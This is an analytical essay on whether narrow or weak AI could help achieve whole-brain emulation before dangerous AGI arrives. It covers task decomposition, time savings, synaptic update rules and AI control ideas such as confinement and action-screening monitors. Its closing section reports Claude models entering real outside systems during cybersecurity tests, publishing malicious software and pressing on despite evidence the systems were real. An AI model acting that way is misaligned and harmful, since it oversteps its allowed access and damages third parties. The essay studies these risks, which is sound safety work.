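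An engineering example shows how the parts could fit together. One system talks to the client and turns sketches and wishes into a rough description. Another turns the description into exact specifications. The core of the process then generates possible designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications, and a shared library stores the good ones for later projects. None of these systems has the job of improving itself or changing the world in general. Drexler points out that human engineers already organise their work this way, and that a single AGI would still have to carry out the same steps, hidden inside one system.

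This is a good argument that a large project does not need one AI in charge of everything. But Drexler expects many of the services to be superhuman at their tasks, and he expects their safety to come from their limited purposes, human oversight and AI systems that criticise each other's work. He also warns that such services could help malicious people or help someone build a dangerous AGI, and he says researchers need to study how to keep a collection of services from behaving like a single agent. Drexler therefore shows how to divide the work, but not that every part has a required capability below d.

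It has also become common to train one large general model and adapt it to many tasks, whereas many readers took Drexler to be describing a new model trained from scratch for each task. Neuron tracing is an exception so far, but the coding assistants that would help assemble an emulation are general models. A project that divides its work into fifty parts may therefore use the same powerful AI for thirty of them.

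### A machine that uploads tissue

A proposal on an internet forum divides the work of emulation differently. A limited AGI would build a molecular machine that could copy living tissue into a computer without damaging the tissue. The AGI would work only with organs other than the brain, or perhaps with very small brains, but the machine would learn to copy tissue in general. People would then stop using the AGI, test the machine on more and more complex animals, and finally use it on humans. The proposer thought the emulations would be inefficient but that the plan was not obviously doomed.

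The attraction is that the AGI would never have to study a human mind. But it would still have to master molecular machinery, and Yudkowsky most fears AIs with that ability. His standard story of how an AI kills everyone begins with one that can design such machines. Building the uploader would therefore almost certainly take an AI above d, even though the later steps need no AGI. The machine would also have to learn by itself how to copy unfamiliar tissue, so some of the dangerous ability may just have moved from the AGI into the machine.

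Success with other organs would prove little about brains, because a copied piece of liver can work perfectly even if the machine hasn't captured how synapses store memories. Other participants in the discussion suspected that neuroscience would be the main obstacle, and that an AI good enough at neuroscience would have to be fairly general.

### Practising on the real task

An AI normally becomes good at something through a great deal of practice, but point 11 of *AGI Ruin* argues that it could not get that much practice at a pivotal act. A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, and nobody would get even a thousand attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice the first few. The AI would therefore have to practise on something cheap and safe, then apply what it had learned to a very different task. An AI that cannot do this is useless for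 the pivotal act. If it can, its abilities reach far beyond its training, and its developers cannot rely on its good behaviour reaching equally far. Yudkowsky knows of no case in which safe, cheap practice produces an ability that is enough to save the world.

Christiano replies that developers are likely to train AI on the small tasks and let the project combine the results. For tracing and proofreading, this answers the objection completely. Proofreading programs are trained on decisions from real brain maps and then make more decisions of the same kind, so nothing they learn has to carry over from a toy problem to a world-changing one. They may have to adapt to another species or microscope, but researchers can supply a few thousand corrected examples from the new tissue.

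The emulation as a whole is different, because there is no quick and easy way to practise it many times. Still, a failed emulation does much less harm than a failed attempt to burn the world's GPUs, because it does not alert an opponent and the team can correct the model and run it again. Scientists can also practise on a worm, a fly, a fish and a mouse before attempting a human. This is far fewer than a million attempts, but people have learned to build bridges and aircraft with far fewer too, because engineers understand why a design failed. Machine learning does not require that understanding, but a person or an AI working on emulation will need it.

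### AlphaFold and the missing examples

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated in writing how much narrow AI could do. Ngo asked what it would take to invent nanotechnology and whether AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, did only a small part of the job. Yudkowsky agreed emphatically that it did. He said AlphaFold lacked the concepts that the rest of the job required, and had no machinery for inventing them or for using them if somebody else supplied them. He gave this as the reason DeepMind had not taken over the world the year before.

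Ngo found this fairly persuasive but expected people to find "increasingly clever ways to leverage narrow systems" and so have them do more and more of the work. If a project lacked simulations to train one AI, for instance, people might train another to help provide them. Yudkowsky objected that this was circular, because if there are too few samples to train an AI on a problem, there are also too few to train a second AI to generate more.

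Research on brain maps offers some evidence for each side. Google's axon generator improved the tools that assemble neurons, as Ngo would have expected, but only because scientists already had many real axons for it to learn from. Similarly, a network that predicts protein stains has to learn from tissue that somebody has already stained. In both cases narrow AI got more use out of existing examples but didn't supply information about anything that nobody had measured.

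Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong for update rules, where the measurements do not exist. A network trained to generate imaginary synapses would repeat whatever its developers had assumed about real ones. But technicians can collect more samples by running experiments for ten years, with narrow tools to help them read the results, and this doesn't require a new kind of AI. Missing data makes a part slow and expensive to develop, but not dangerous unless the project cannot wait and turns to a much stronger AI that might manage with less data.

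The two also disagreed about how much theory a new technology requires. Ngo suggested that people could build early versions of car engines without relying much on the deep principles that govern them. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines did not work until engineers understood heat mathematically. The history of steam engines partly supports both views. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines, but James Watt's far more efficient design drew on careful measurements of heat. The first crude emulations may likewise need less theory than good ones, which would help someone trying to emulate a fly but would be much less help to someone trying to emulate a researcher.

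### Who fits the parts together?

Somebody has to decide which parts the project needs and make sure they fit together. People already do this for brain maps, and Ngo gave a general reason to expect them to continue. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, he argued that at every stage of AI development, people will do whatever AI cannot yet do. Yudkowsky partly agreed, foreseeing new industries that would be "mostly human plus one thing that pre-AGI does", which fairly describes brain mapping today.

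Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would use this combination for something ambitious. He expected businesses to make their first few billion dollars where regulation is light and then stop, and he saw huge barriers to doing huge things quickly with narrow AI. This is a prediction about what people will do, not what the tools can do. It is a serious worry for emulation, which could cost tens of billions of dollars and earn little until it succeeds. But a government that thought emulation important could pay for it without expecting a profit, so the lack of early profit does not force anyone to use a stronger AI.

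Difficult thinking may also be hard to divide. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to somebody who had not seen the problem. A single programmer would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one of these puzzles. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. Some used up their ten minutes reading what others had written. In a chain of 41 people, a mistake in one line of code survived to the end because nobody had time to find it.

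The organisers drew only a cautious conclusion, because the players were inexperienced and no control group worked on the same puzzles in the usual way. According to one player, the relay worked best when the notes left a clear, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. That player could do the job without understanding the whole puzzle, but somebody had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that it needed a fast test.

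An engineer who had worked in many design teams said that ten people could design a better device than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining their work to each other, until each understood much of what the others did. A problem with a laser was sometimes easiest to solve by changing the software, and a problem with a chip by asking what the customer really wanted. The engineer thought replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

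Emulation has many problems of this kind. If software keeps losing track of an axon at damaged sections, the fix may be better software, thinner sections or a different way of preserving the brain. If modellers find they need data on a molecule that nobody stained, they have to decide whether to prepare more tissue, possibly from another brain, or look for a model that doesn't need that data. Making these decisions well requires knowing about more than one step.

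Even so, the relay is a poor guide to how an emulation project would work, because scientists can spend years on their part and talk to each other whenever they like. One sharp critic of dividing up intellectual work accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work successfully. Much of brain mapping resembles a production line, with standard images going in and standard wiring diagrams coming out. Dividing the work becomes a problem after the mapping, because modellers don't yet know what they need from the earlier steps.

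The most serious problem for the decomposition reply may be that people can do the joining work, but too slowly. Christiano himself expects the collaborative projects to become increasingly automated. Drexler argues that people can keep control of fast research without slowing it down, depending on their role. In *participation*, people carry out some of the steps, so the rest of the work may have to wait for them. In *guidance*, they set goals and assess results, and in *monitoring*, they watch for trouble and intervene. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the main research cycle, so they don't have to delay it.

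Drexler makes this argument about research into basic AI methods, where software can test software. He explicitly excludes projects that act on the outside world, many of which he expects to need repeated trials with extensive human involvement. Emulation is one of these projects. Choosing which molecule to stain next is a form of human involvement, and the microscopes may go unused until someone has chosen.

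If an impatient project gives such choices to an AI, that AI needs an overview of all the parts. It has to set priorities, notice when two teams have misunderstood each other and change the plan after a surprise. These abilities would also help an AI carry out a plan of its own. Even if every tool below it were harmless, r(J) might exceed d.

Another disadvantage of using a general AI in this role is that an AI able to manage a scientific project could probably also speed up AI research, which a program that proofreads neurons does not do. When a sceptic asked Christiano why AI that accelerates research would not just bring dangerous AI sooner, he said he expected future systems to automate both his own job of alignment research and the jobs of people who make AI more capable. He thought the world could still benefit if good and dangerous developments accelerated equally. Equal acceleration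 is not enough for emulation, because it has to overtake AGI.

### How much time could narrow tools save?

People could avoid these risks by keeping the joining work and using AI only for tasks that narrow tools do well. Suppose emulation would take T more years without AI. AI can speed up the tasks that take up a share f of that time, making them s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The time left is then

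T × ((1 − f) + f/s),

and the whole project goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

The table assumes that T is 60 years. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured f or s for emulation.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up (f) | Years left if those tasks go 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
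|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.0 | 30.3 | 30 |
| 70% | 22.2 | 18.4 | 18 |
| 90% | 11.4 | 6.5 | 6 |

With f at 70% and s at 100, the project goes about 3.3 times as fast and saves more than 41 years. With f at 90%, it goes about nine times as fast and saves more than 53 years. Weak tools could save decades without helping with the hardest part, but no improvement in those tools would bring the remaining time below 18 years in the first case or 6 years in the second.

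Making the tools faster soon stops being worthwhile. When the tools speed up 70% of the work (f = 70%), going from 10 times to 100 times as fast saves less than four years. Extending them to more of the work, so that f rises from 70% to 90%, saves almost twelve. Once software can proofread quickly enough, a project gains more from automating another slow step than from improving the proofreading software further.

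The share f refers to calendar time, not labour. Proofreading might take up nearly all of a project's working hours but only a few years of its length, because thousands of people can do it at once. The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another. If mapping would take 60 years and brain theory 40, and scientists pursue both at the same time, making mapping 100 times as fast shortens the total only from 60 years to 40. T has to be the time without help from AI, so Schons's forecasts, which assume such help, cannot be used for it.

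Counting from the end of 2026, 18.4 years would put emulation in 2045, and 6.5 years would put it in 2033. Emulation in 2045 would be soon enough if AGI arrived in 2050, but not if it arrived in 2035. Emulation in 2033 would give emulated researchers a year or two to work before AGI arrived in 2035, which is not much time if they run at only a few times human speed.

The formula also shows why people might be more tempted to hand their joining work to a general AI as the harmless, narrow tools improve. Suppose the joining work takes 3 of the original 60 years, and a general AI could do it in a few months, saving 2.7 years. At the start, this would shorten the project by less than 5%, which hardly seems worth the risk. Once narrow tools have cut the total to 6.5 years, the same saving would shorten it by over 40%.

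Growing cells and soaking tissue probably account for only a small part of the remaining time. By djbinder's estimate, a superintelligence could finish within two years, even though it would have to wait for biological processes. If the minimum is 6 or 18 years, most of that time would therefore be spent on work that people do slowly, such as building equipment, making decisions and working out how neurons change.

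So the required capability depends on the deadline. If people have 60 years and can eventually work out the theory themselves, they may need no AI at all, and r is zero. If they have 20 years, tools that trace neurons and clean up recordings might be enough, if people can finish everything else in about 18. With less time than that, an AI has to take over some of the work people were going to do. Yudkowsky's claim that r is at least d could therefore be true for a near deadline but false for a distant one. Which deadlines count as near depends mostly on how long the missing neuroscience takes and whether an AI that sped it up would still be harmless.

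## Can the missing neuroscience be found without a dangerous AI?

Weak AI looks less adequate for finding the update rules than for any other part of emulation. An AI that worked out the rules might have to think in ways that Yudkowsky considers dangerous in any machine. But with enough measurements, it might be possible to find the rules without any very new ideas.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

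A connectome captures a brain at a single moment. It shows which neurons have synapses on which others, and the size of each synapse indicates roughly how strong it is, but not how that strength will change if both neurons fire a hundred times in the next minute. That change depends on molecules that look alike under an electron microscope, such as different types of receptor, and on chemical reactions that stopped when technicians preserved the tissue.

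A trained artificial neural network has a similar gap. Anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, can run it. But the weights do not reveal the training procedure, and without one the network cannot learn anything more. Developers can accept this because they usually train a network before using it, whereas a brain keeps learning while it is in use.

The brain also changes at several speeds. Neurons respond to their inputs within milliseconds, and biophysicists have tested equations describing these responses for decades. A busy synapse may become stronger or weaker for about a second and then recover. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and whole synapses appear and disappear over days or weeks. The slower changes involve more of the cell, including its genes and the proteins it builds, and scientists understand these changes less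 well.

An emulation without update rules keeps every synapse at the strength it had when the person died. djbinder expects it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It might finish a sentence or recall a childhood holiday, but it would soon forget doing so. It could leave itself notes, as the volunteer programmers did when they had ten minutes each with a puzzle, but it would run into the same difficulties. Neuroscientists could still use it to study perception, but it could not do research that takes months.

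Slightly wrong rules could do more harm than none, because the errors accumulate. If a synapse that should stay constant strengthens by 0.1% an hour, nobody will notice in a ten-minute test, but its strength will double within a month. Real brains have mechanisms that pull synapses back towards a normal range, and an emulation would need accurate versions of those too.

Medicine gives some idea of how sensitive the rules are. Lack of sleep and benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, both impair people's ability to form new memories, but people who lose a large piece of brain to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. djbinder infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would stay coherent but drift away from the original person, much as someone might after using a drug for a long time.

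### Watching synapses change

To work out the rules, researchers would like to follow many synapses while an animal learns and record the activity that caused each change. Electron and expansion microscopy cannot do this because they require dead tissue.

Other microscopes can follow some synapses in living animals. *Visualizing synaptic plasticity in vivo by large-scale imaging of endogenous AMPA receptors* (Graves, Roth and colleagues, 2021) describes mice bred so that their AMPA receptors glow. These receptors detect glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal, and a synapse with more of them generally responds more strongly. The team imaged hundreds of thousands of synapses in behaving mice, using software to detect them automatically. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that Zanichelli and colleagues describe contains about 523 million synapses, more than 500 times as many as the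 team imaged.

Researchers can also image the same synapse repeatedly over weeks. *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* uses images of individual spines in mice that were learning a movement. Spines are the small bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. A fluorescent protein lit up whenever glutamate arrived at a spine, which shows when a signal comes in but not how strongly the receiving neuron responds. The microscope also missed the thinnest protrusions, where most of the inactive synapses are.

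These experiments have shown that the rules cannot be very simple. *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice* reports that early in learning, about a third of new spines appear in clusters, most of them neighbouring pairs. So what happens to a synapse probably depends on what is happening next to it, and a model that treats each neuron as a single point leaves out where its synapses are. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a review, describes an experiment in which animals learned to tell sounds apart. Which connections changed depended on which sounds led to a reward, so the firing of the two neurons at a synapse was not enough to predict the result. Reward signals travel partly by chemicals that spread through the brain. Neurons use hundreds of such modulating chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that sensors exist for only a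 small fraction of them.

So each method measures one or two of the things that matter, at a small share of synapses, mostly near the brain's surface. Nobody has yet measured all of those things at the same synapse while an animal learns.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest place to solve this problem. Biologists have had its wiring since 1986 and now have about ten complete connectomes, from both sexes and five stages of development. Yet BAAIWorm, the most ambitious model, does not represent any particular worm. It also keeps the strengths of its synapses fixed, so it cannot learn anything, while real worms can learn, for instance, to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made them ill.

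It is hard to say what has been missing. Biologists may lack an important idea about how the worm's neurons work. They certainly lack measurements of the neurons' activity and of the neuropeptides. The field is also short of people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating the brain of any species. Forty years of effort on that scale is weak evidence of what a well-funded project could do in ten.

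Experiments on the worm could still settle whether emulation needs a new theory or only more measurement. Researchers have proposed using light to switch its neurons on and off systematically, until they know how each one responds to its inputs. If this produced an emulated worm that learned as real worms do, without a new theory, measurement would have been enough for at least one animal. If the team measured everything it could think of and the model still failed, the case for a missing idea would be much stronger.

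### Deep and shallow thought

In late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could have scientific ideas without being dangerous. Yudkowsky distinguished deep thinking from shallow thinking, and said that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, did a great deal of the shallow kind. It could produce plausible sentences about economics by rearranging what it had read, which he considered about as relevant to scientific talent as a calculator's perfect arithmetic. He added that some universities produce papers in much the same way, though with more skill, and that these papers don't produce progress either.

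Yudkowsky described science as taking some very shallow steps, many of medium depth and an occasional very deep one, and said it fails if any kind is missing. When Ngo asked what thinking it would take to invent nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's answer included giving up assumptions that had shaped one's earlier questions and answers, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out what to ask next. An AI would have to do all this in unfamiliar fields, where it would be impractical to give it a billion practice examples. Unfortunately, the search for update rules fits this description well.

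Yudkowsky then asked why an AI this powerful would not also notice the humans in the world, or itself. He did not spell out the reasoning, but it follows fairly naturally from his list. An AI that can question its own assumptions in fields far from its training can also question assumptions about its own situation, including the computers it runs on and the people who decide what it does next.

Ngo wondered whether scientists make discoveries by deliberately setting goals and testing hypotheses, or whether insights come from pattern-matching that has little to do with their consequences in the world. In the second case, an AI might supply the insights without pursuing any goal. Yudkowsky replied that discovery works the first way, not the second. He argued that flashes of insight come to people who were looking in the right places, guided by intuitions that past successes and failures had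 trained. Ngo thought this might hold for humans mainly because evolution never adapted them to science. In sport, to which evolution did adapt them, he said, a coach can decide what to practise while the player relies almost entirely on trained reflexes.

Yudkowsky's question has less force against an AI with narrow inputs. A network given only measurements of synapses has very little from which to infer that it has makers, however clever its ideas about synapses are. But new ideas often come from other fields, so an AI meant to produce them would probably need to read widely. Today's language models have read a lot about people and AI, and they do not need deep thought to know that both exist. The worry is that they will use this knowledge for purposes of their own.

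### What the forecasts got right

Ngo predicted during the debate that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly," and expected this to take new techniques. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. He pointed out that machines had mastered Go but not mathematics.

Yudkowsky also considered whether GPT-4 would write reasonable and correct science papers. He was pretty sure it would not, and nearly as sure about a GPT-5 that was simply a larger GPT-3. He was less sure about what people might manage five years later, which is now. He could not rule out an AI scientist that had "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", but it would have surprised him. He thought a system able to write such papers would more likely have learned enough shallow things to add up to something deep.

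He was right about GPT-4. No language model resolved even a moderately famous mathematical problem until May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture, as Williams recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Progress was then extremely fast. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706 significant ones, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, repeats *Quanta Magazine*'s figure of 377, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently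 speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Mathematics did yield within five years of Ngo's prediction, but it is much less clear whether it yielded to shallow thought. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This resembles Ngo's coach and player. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of code, and that a version in ordinary language passed 250,000 pages before Alpöge gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Ngo could take this length as a sign of very many small steps.

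Yudkowsky could reply that the long proof may contain a deep idea. Tao had said in March that mathematicians value the problem because a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Claude supplied that, it did what Yudkowsky said shallow systems could not do. The proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to tell whether it did, but mathematicians will be able to judge once they understand it.

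Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". This is consistent with Arbital's view that proving it would not be pivotal, since the danger would come from what else an AI that can help find the proof may be able to do. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

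Ngo and Yudkowsky both expected mathematics to be easier for AI than science, so the run of proofs in autumn 2026 can't settle their disagreement. But it does cast some doubt on Yudkowsky's claim that training without general intelligence would probably stall below the level of ordinary people. He was answering Ngo's argument that it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI came to outdo ordinary people at research and then stopped in the small gap between them and Einstein. Given the proofs, either shallow methods go much further than Yudkowsky thought, or today's best models already think deeply. In the first case, an AI might find the update rules and remain harmless, but in the second, AI may already have some of the abilities he feared.

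### Checking a proof and checking a synapse

AI has not done anything comparable for plasticity. One reason to expect slower progress there is that answers take longer to check than in mathematics, where checking is almost immediate.

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, checked the proof. Such checking lets people trust a proof they cannot read. It also lets an AI practise, because it can try a step, find out immediately whether it is valid, and try again.

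If an update rule predicts how a synapse will change over a week, testing it takes at least a week, and growing the neurons for the test takes one to three months. A laboratory can test many dishes at once, but if each experiment depends on the last, it will complete between four and twelve rounds a year. The goal is also vaguer than proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was stated in 1859, because neuroscientists have not agreed on what an adequate set of update rules would have to predict, or how accurately.

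Plasticity is an easier subject than mathematics in one respect, because emulation only needs rules that work. Mathematicians want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and as Torres points out, checking a proof does not explain it. If an AI produced a million-term formula that correctly predicted how synapses change, programmers could use it without understanding it. But nobody could read the formula, and tests of it would be slow and partial, so it would matter a great deal whether the AI could have had a reason to mislead them.

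### Measurement in place of insight

A simple program that fits curves to data has no such reasons. Suppose a neuron of type X starts in state Y, receives inputs Z for a time T, and ends in state W. With enough examples, an ordinary neural network could learn a function f that predicts the outcome:

W = f(X, Y, Z, T)

Having f means having the update rules, even if nobody can explain them. The network would be about as narrow as a proofreading program, because it would have learned only how cells change.

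djbinder's memo estimates what it would cost to collect the examples from neurons that technicians grow in dishes, stimulate and stain. Each measurement adds roughly $30 to $100 to the bill. The table gives the memo's estimates for a campaign of about a year. The last column is an illustration that assumes 3,000 types of neuron.

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cell-culture systems | Total cost | Measurements per type |
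|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | about $5 million | 3 |
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | about $100 million | 333 |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $0.5–1 billion | 3,333 |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5–10 billion | 33,333 |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | 50,000 | $0.5–1 trillion | 3.3 million |

djbinder leaves open how many measurements are needed to find the rules. A million might be enough if scientists can study each type of neuron separately, and that would cost little compared with the billions a brain scan would cost. If the rules depend heavily on context, or on how different types affect each other, the number could be a hundred million or more, which would cost more than the scan.

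Suppose the change in a neuron depends on ten factors, such as its recent firing, the level of a hormone and the amount of a certain protein. If each factor is either high or low, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, about three times the 333 measurements per type that $100 million would buy. With three levels for each factor, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, too many for even the $10 billion campaign to test each one once. Curve-fitting can therefore work only if the rules are regular enough to predict the untested combinations from the tested ones. If the ten factors had separate effects that simply added up, a few dozen good measurements per type might be enough. Some biological problems are regular enough for this approach. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from those that laboratories had collected over decades, without a new theory of how proteins fold.

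Even if the rules are regular, three other conditions have to hold. The stains have to show the molecules that affect how neurons behave, or neurons that look identical will behave differently. Neurons in a dish have to follow the same rules as neurons in a living brain, where activity is far more varied and the chemical surroundings keep changing. And the fitted rules have to stay accurate when a computer applies them millions of times in a row, since even a tiny bias would build up.

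Measuring a neuron kills it, so researchers also have to infer its starting state from other neurons grown in the same way. If those neurons vary a lot, the network will learn the average change and miss much of what makes one synapse end up different from its neighbour, and memories presumably depend on those differences.

A detailed computer simulation of a synapse would avoid this, because researchers could inspect it at every moment without destroying anything. But it would be expensive. In a 2025 simulation by Bartol and colleagues, ten seconds in a single dendritic spine took about 2,400 processor core-hours. Lasting changes take minutes to hours and involve many more molecules, and djbinder estimates that a useful simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million. Better algorithms could reduce this by orders of magnitude, and a very capable AI might well find them. Simulation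 would therefore give a project more reason to use a stronger AI than any other way of replacing insight with data.

However researchers collect the data, their first attempt will probably fail. They will then have to guess what they left out, which might be a hormone, a neighbouring cell or some slower process. Neuroscientists already make such guesses, but each wrong one might add another year and another few hundred million dollars. A project with twenty years has time for many wrong guesses, but one with three years would need an AI that guesses much better than people do. Such an AI would have to be good at working out which questions to ask, which is one of the deep abilities on Yudkowsky's list.

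### An AI that may not think about minds

Designers could try to let an AI think deeply about cells while keeping it ignorant of people. The genie in Arbital's uploading example is one such AI. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* explains that its designers allow it to use only an approved class of models of minds. Such a genie would be bad at deceiving its programmers, because deception takes a good model of what they believe. It also would not run a model of a person detailed enough that the model itself could suffer.

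This answers the question of why a powerful AI would not notice humans: its designers would prevent it. But it does not make the AI passively safe. An AI that can build molecular machines could kill people without understanding them, and according to Arbital, designers would still have to solve most of the other problems of controlling a genie. They would also need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model anything that humans partly affect. One option is for people to approve each new subject before the AI may think about it. If the AI proposed one every second, they would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

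In a comment on the proposal, Paul Christiano doubted that it was worth much attention. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI but would be in trouble as soon as it started thinking about people. He thought this would mean something was deeply wrong with the AI, and that the flaw would probably cause trouble in some other way.

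*Thoughts on Human Models* offers a more practical reason for the restriction. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the design looks good to the people who check it. If the AI has a lot of information about people, the design may look good because the AI has learned what they tend to approve of. Their approval is better evidence that the design is sound if the AI has information only about transport. Such evidence would be valuable for update rules, since people have no quick way to tell a true theory of memory from one that is merely persuasive. However, a strict ban on information about people would rule out a useful kind of oversight, because people who supervise and correct an AI's reasoning also teach it about themselves.

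Arbital's example assumes that the ban could survive a task about human brains. A ban seems workable for research on single neurons, because the rule by which a synapse changes contains no more information about anyone's beliefs than a transistor's design contains about the programs that run on it. The ban becomes harder to apply as the model gets larger. A simulated patch of cortex that learns to recognise shapes is already a model of part of a mind, and nobody knows where the approved class should end. Working on mice would not avoid the problem, because their cortex is organised much like ours.

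The genie's orders to run brains with as little error as possible are another weak point. Every emulation will contain some errors, so the genie must decide which ones to reduce. An error that slightly alters somebody's handwriting hardly matters, while one that removes their concern for other people would be a disaster. Telling these apart requires knowing a lot about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out more generally that even abstract puzzles contain a little information about their designers. Operators could give the genie a numerical target, such as matching the firing of individual neurons, but they would then be trusting their own guess about which errors are harmless.

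General language models cannot meet the condition, because developers train them on human writing. A network trained only on data from cells in dishes meets it without any ban, since those data contain nothing about people. If such a network proved good enough, people would have to do the work that involves minds. They would put the rules into an emulation, run it for months, and judge for themselves whether the person in it was still sane.

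## Are the AI systems that do research today weak enough to be safe?

A network trained only on measurements of cells is about as harmless as software gets. But much of the AI that now does research is general language models working as *agents*, which read files, write and run programs, and work for hours without further instructions. If these agents are below the danger threshold d, an emulation project can use them for any job they do well, including the joining work.

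### Three ways to be weak

An AI can be called weak because it has little ability of any kind, because it is able in only one domain, however brilliant it is there, or because it has few means of acting on the world. It can be weak in one of these senses and strong in the others.

| | Overall ability | Domain | Means of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-tracing network | Very low | Images of brain tissue | Labels voxels in a file |
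| AlphaFold 2 | Low | Protein shapes, which it predicts better than any person | Outputs a structure |
| General research agent | High | Most work that people do on a computer | Runs programs, and uses the internet unless somebody prevents it |

The tracing network is weak in every sense. AlphaFold 2 is strong only in its own domain, and people decide what to do with the structures it predicts. Both are passively safe. A general agent is highly capable in many domains, so people can make it weak only by confining it, for example by cutting off its access to the internet and other machines.

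Confinement does not make an agent passively safe, because the agent keeps all its abilities and is harmless only while the confinement holds. The tracing network, by contrast, would do nothing new if somebody connected it to the internet by mistake.

### How much research agents do

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any of it. The estimate's accuracy depends on the judgement of Anthropic's own models, which provided the ratings behind it, and the company profits if Claude looks capable. But other figures also point to rapid growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the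 company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025.

Research has not sped up nearly as much. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. AI research is a favourable case because most of its experiments run on computers. Emulation research also needs microscopes and living cells, so the same agents would probably speed it up less.

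About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Nobody could watch them all, so software screened each action before it took effect. It made over a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Some of these may have been false alarms. Still, if Anthropic thought its agents were too weak to do harm, it would have little reason to screen everything they did.

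### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products, which is normal for such tests. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

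In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described this incident and two others in July, when the company thought all three were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour.

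Anthropic changed its mind after further experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also reran the model from points partway through the incident, with added hints that the internet was real. The hints made it mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

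Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack in reruns. The fourth incident involved an early version of an older model, which Anthropic has studied less. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no evidence that any of the models had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

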